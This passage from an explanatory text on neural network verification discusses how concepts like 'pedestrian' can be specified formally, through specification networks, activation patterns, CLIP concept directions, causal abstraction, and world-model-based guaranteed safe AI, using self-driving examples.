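Verification tools can handle this because *g* is just more arithmetic. Xie and colleagues recommend training *g* on different data from *f*, preferably with a different design, so that the two do not share systematic errors. They suggest that regulators might one day supply specification networks as references.

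Their experiments used much simpler tasks than driving. For each of ten digits and ten German traffic signs, they trained a classifier *f* and a specification network *g*, with only three small layers between input and output. The tool had to prove that whenever *g* recognised a picture as a 7, for example, *f* also labelled it as a 7. For the digits, it found counterexamples in all but one case, where it ran out of time. For the traffic signs, it proved the property for every classifier.

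Xie and colleagues think the second result is due to the low resolution of the traffic sign images, which they had reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. Another possible explanation is that *g* never answered "yes", in which case the property would hold for any *f*. They do not report how accurate their specification networks were.

In another of their experiments, the undefined concept was a realistic picture. A tool that searches all possible inputs often finds counterexamples that look like random noise, which a camera would never produce. Xie and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and restricted the property to pictures that the autoencoder rebuilt accurately. The counterexamples then looked much more like digits, but "realistic" now meant only that this autoencoder could rebuild the picture accurately.

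### A specification network that is wrong on 1% of frames

Suppose a tool has proved, for every possible frame, that the car decelerates whenever *g* detects a stop sign. On the streets where the car drives, *g* is wrong on 1% of frames. Out of 10,000 frames, 200 show a stop sign and *g* makes 100 errors. The proof's value depends on whether those errors are missed stop signs or false detections.

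| Errors made by *g* | Frames with a sign that the proof covers | Frames without a sign on which the car must decelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 missed signs | 100 of 200 | 0 |
| 50 missed signs, 50 false alarms | 150 of 200 | 50 |
| 100 false alarms | 200 of 200 | 100 |

The proof guarantees that the car decelerates for every sign *g* detects, including signs in frames that nobody has collected. On these streets, the car can therefore fail to decelerate for a sign in at most 1% of all frames, but those could be half of the frames that show a sign. If signs appeared in only 1% of frames, a *g* that always output "no" would also be wrong on only 1% of frames, and the proof would not guarantee that the car decelerates for any sign.

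The car may still decelerate for signs that *g* misses. If *f* also missed 1% of signs, and its errors were independent of *g*'s, both would rarely miss the same sign. But a sign half covered in snow is hard for both networks to recognize, especially if they were trained on similar images. The proof would not reveal this shared weakness, because it does not constrain *f* when *g* outputs "no".

In another city, the proven link between *f* and *g* would still hold, but the 1% might not. The engineer would have to measure how often *g* misses signs there, using frames in which people had labelled the signs. She could make *g* answer "yes" more readily to miss fewer signs, but the car would then have to decelerate for more false alarms, and the proof would be harder because it would have to cover more frames.

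### Patterns of active units

Geng and colleagues took their specification from the network under test rather than from a second network. Each ReLU unit is either active, with a positive output, or inactive, with an output of 0. To specify the digit 1, they listed the units that were active for at least 99% of the training pictures of a 1, and the units that were inactive for at least 99% of them. A picture follows this *activation pattern* if it puts every unit on the list in its listed state.

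The tool then has to prove that every input following the pattern gets the label "1". It succeeded for a network with four layers of 256 units. Of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, which the network had not trained on, 84% followed the pattern and so were covered by the proof.

The result depends on the 99% threshold. A lower threshold puts more units on the list, so fewer pictures agree with all of them.

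| Share of training pictures that must agree on a unit | Test pictures of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test pictures of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 of 1,135 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 of 1,135 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 of 1,135 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 of 1,135 | 0 |

At 100%, the pattern was too loose, and the tool found inputs that followed it but got a different label.

In the follow-up, Geng and colleagues removed units from the list one at a time, as long as the tool could still prove the property. The pattern for the digit 1 shrank from 745 units to 491, and its measured coverage of the test pictures rose from 70% to 99%. For the "weak left" advice from ACAS Xu, a pattern learned from three reference points covered 10.61% of the relevant area, compared with 4.23% for the small regions around those points. A pruned pattern learned from the whole area covered 32.43%.

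These are large improvements over small neighbourhoods. Geng and colleagues also call their pattern for the digit 1 a candidate for a machine-checkable definition of that digit. This seems too strong, since the proof is about inputs that the network processes the way it usually processes a 1. In the example of the classifier that associated wolves with snow, the pattern for "wolf" might well include units that respond to snow. A tool could then prove that every input following the pattern gets the label "wolf", even if some of those inputs show a husky in the snow.

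Geng and colleagues show a test picture that follows the verified pattern for a 1, although its human label is 7. They point out that such pictures also look ambiguous to people, so the label may be wrong. Someone has to look at the picture to decide, because the activation pattern can't show whether the label is right. For "pedestrian", a picture of a woman pushing a bicycle might not follow any pattern, and then the proof would not cover it.

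### Concepts read through captions

If a specification could use ordinary words, the engineer would not have to train a new network for every condition. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, tried this with CLIP, a model trained to turn a picture and its caption into vectors that point in similar directions. To get a direction for "metallic", they averaged the vectors for captions such as "a photo of a metallic object".

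They used these directions to examine an image classifier with ten categories. A typical specification was that if the classifier labels a picture as a truck, "wheels" should be more strongly present in it than "ears". They chose 18 concepts of this kind, and counted a concept as relevant to a category if it applied to more than 70% of the category's training pictures, and as irrelevant otherwise. Trucks had six relevant concepts and 12 irrelevant ones, and comparing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons. The ten categories together gave 522.

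The classifier's activations are not CLIP vectors, so Mangal and colleagues fitted an affine map between the two, the same kind of map that Dingeto and Duan used to repair old probes. If *w* is the classifier's activation, the corresponding CLIP vector is roughly *z* = *Mw* + *d*. The strength of a concept with direction *q* is the cosine of the angle between *z* and *q*, so "wheels" is stronger than "ears" if

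*z* · *q*_wheels / (|*z*| |*q*_wheels|) > *z* · *q*_ears / (|*z*| |*q*_ears|).

The length |*z*| appears on both sides and cancels, leaving a linear inequality in *w*. The classifier's last step was also linear, so a solver could check each specification within a few seconds.

On test pictures, the comparisons for trucks usually came out as expected, except for some involving the concept "text". Proving them for a region of activations was much harder. The widest regions contained every activation whose numbers lay between the lowest and highest values for pictures the classifier labelled as trucks. The solver found violations in these regions and fewer in smaller ones. The few regions where it found none for any specification each contained only a single activation. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like the proofs about small neighbourhoods.

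Many violations may come from activations that no real picture would produce. Mangal and colleagues say that formally defining realistic inputs is still an open challenge.

The map between the two models also loses information, explaining about 79% of the variation in the CLIP vectors for test pictures. In one example, the classifier labelled a picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP labelled it correctly when given the picture itself, but labelled it as a ship when given the translated activation.

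Even a perfect map would only show how the classifier's answers relate to CLIP's concepts. CLIP learned "wheels" from examples, as it would have learned "pedestrian". If few captions described someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, the specification could miss the same case as the network it was supposed to check.

### The role of a concept inside a network

*Causal abstraction* specifies a concept by its causes and effects inside a network. The engineer writes a simple algorithm with named variables, then tests whether parts of the network play the same roles as those variables. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) developed a test for this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

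Suppose the engineer thinks her network works as follows:

1. *V* is 1 if there is a person ahead, and otherwise 0.
2. *C* is 1 if the nearest object ahead is within 20 metres, and otherwise 0.
3. The car brakes if *V* and *C* are both 1.

She suspects that a certain part of the network's activation plays the role of *V*. One frame, the base, shows a plastic bag 10 metres ahead. Another, the source, shows a jogger 50 metres ahead. The car brakes for neither. To perform an *interchange intervention*, she runs the network on the source and records that part of the activation. Then she runs the network on the base, but replaces the same part with the recorded one.

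In the algorithm, the same swap gives *V* = 1 from the jogger and *C* = 1 from the bag, so the car should brake. If the network also brakes, this is good evidence for her hypothesis, because neither frame alone leads to braking. She repeats the test with many pairs of frames. The *interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree. If they agreed for every possible pair and every variable, the algorithm would be an exact abstraction of the network.

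In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used this method on networks that classified whether one sentence followed from another. A network based on the language model BERT matched parts of a logical algorithm for the task, but a simpler network did not. A later method, distributed alignment search, first rotates the activations so that it can find a variable spread over many units.

This test can show that a network uses a representation, which a probe cannot. But it doesn't define the concept, because the engineer needs the right value of *V* for every frame in the test. If nobody in her frames is pushing a bicycle, "person on foot" and "person on foot without a bicycle" give *V* the same values, so both pass or both fail.

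### Maps that do too much

The test also requires finding the part of the activation that plays the role of *V*, and this step can make the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network matches any algorithm if the map between activations and variables can be any function.

In the braking example, the argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose the network and the algorithm give the same answer for every ordinary frame, and no two frames produce the same activation. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the frame from its activation and look up the right value of *V*. After a swap, the map has to turn the new combination of variables back into an activation. It can use any activation that makes the later layers give the algorithm's answer, as long as enough such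 activations are available. The network then passes every test, even though the map performs the computation that the engineer attributed to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also demonstrated this with language models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, which was to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, but with flexible enough maps they still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%.

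One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Most researchers already do this because they assume that networks store concepts linearly. But causal abstraction does not require that assumption, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Goodman's "grue" raised a similar difficulty, since what counts as simple depends on which concepts one treats as basic.

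Another reply is to judge a map by what it predicts. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to address such questions. A map that merely memorised the frames used to fit it should fail on others, so fresh frames are a better test, particularly if they come from a new setting. The engineer could also fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If that network scored as well as hers, her score would not be evidence about what her network had learned.

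Given these replies, causal abstraction is still a workable method of investigation, but it is not a formal specification in the earlier sense, because restricting it to simple maps relies on an unproven assumption about how networks store concepts.

### Guarantees based on a model of the world

The most ambitious proposal moves the specification out of the network altogether. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues describe a family of approaches with three components:

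- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Seshia, who had earlier described how hard it is to specify perception, is one of the proposal's many co-authors. For a car, the world model might describe where people are and how fast they can move, and the specification might limit the probability of hitting one. "Person" would be a variable in the model, so nobody would have to define a person in terms of pixels to state the requirement.

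The same difficulty returns with the camera, because either the world model also describes how people appear in camera frames, which nobody could do for "pedestrian", or the proof has to rely on an assumption about perception.

An older idea can at least reduce what the proof has to assume. *Safe AI* (2022) describes how to derive a requirement for perception from the safety of the whole system. Let *S* be the set of safe states. The *weakest precondition* is the set of all reports from perception that lead the controller to keep the system in *S*. The requirement is that

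for every state *x* in *S*, perception(*x*) is in this set.

Suppose the controller slows the car for any object within 30 metres, whatever its label. The perception system then only has to detect those objects, and it can label a woman with a bicycle as a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". In the Tempe car, the predicted path depended on the label, so perception would have had to meet a much stricter requirement. Engineers who can choose the controller can sometimes avoid needing a difficult concept such as "pedestrian", but they still have to show that perception meets the weaker requirement.

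Recent work on safety with learned perception makes its assumptions explicit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a set *R* of safe states and an idealised pair: an observer *h*\*, which perceives the state perfectly, and a controller *g*\*, which acts on what *h*\* reports. It assumes that

if *x* is in *R*, then *F*(*x*, *g*\*(*h*\*(*x*))) is in *R*,

where *F* gives the next state. A system with this pair that starts in *R* can never leave it. But the assumption concerns an ideal observer, and somebody has to show how the readings of the real one relate to it.

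*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) allows for mistakes in perception and derives a lower limit on the probability that the system stays safe. The result assumes that the system never enters a "stuck" state, which is not itself unsafe but offers no action that the method can certify as safe. No lower limit is possible from such a state. A car might be in one if it could not tell whether the road ahead was clear and had a lorry close behind it.

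Critics doubt that world models can be good enough for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of things like human biology that are complete enough to give strong guarantees about the physical world. Accurate data on the starting conditions would also be hard to collect.

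This objection is weaker for narrow systems. A world model does not have to predict exactly what a pedestrian will do if it allows for everything a pedestrian could do, and an assumed maximum walking or running speed is easy to defend. The proof will then often favour slow, cautious driving, which may be acceptable. The corresponding limits are much less clear for a system that answers any question or designs new molecules.

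The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas and directed by Dalrymple. Part of the plan was for AI systems to help write the world models and proofs, which people would then inspect. This could make proofs much easier to produce, but people would still have to decide whether the specification matches what they mean.

To specify honesty through effects on the world, the bank might require that its customer-service model never leave a customer with a false belief about an account. The AI's world model would then have to represent what customers believe and how they interpret an answer. The specification would also need a rule for customers who misunderstand a true statement, and for cases where the bank keeps one account holder's information from the other.
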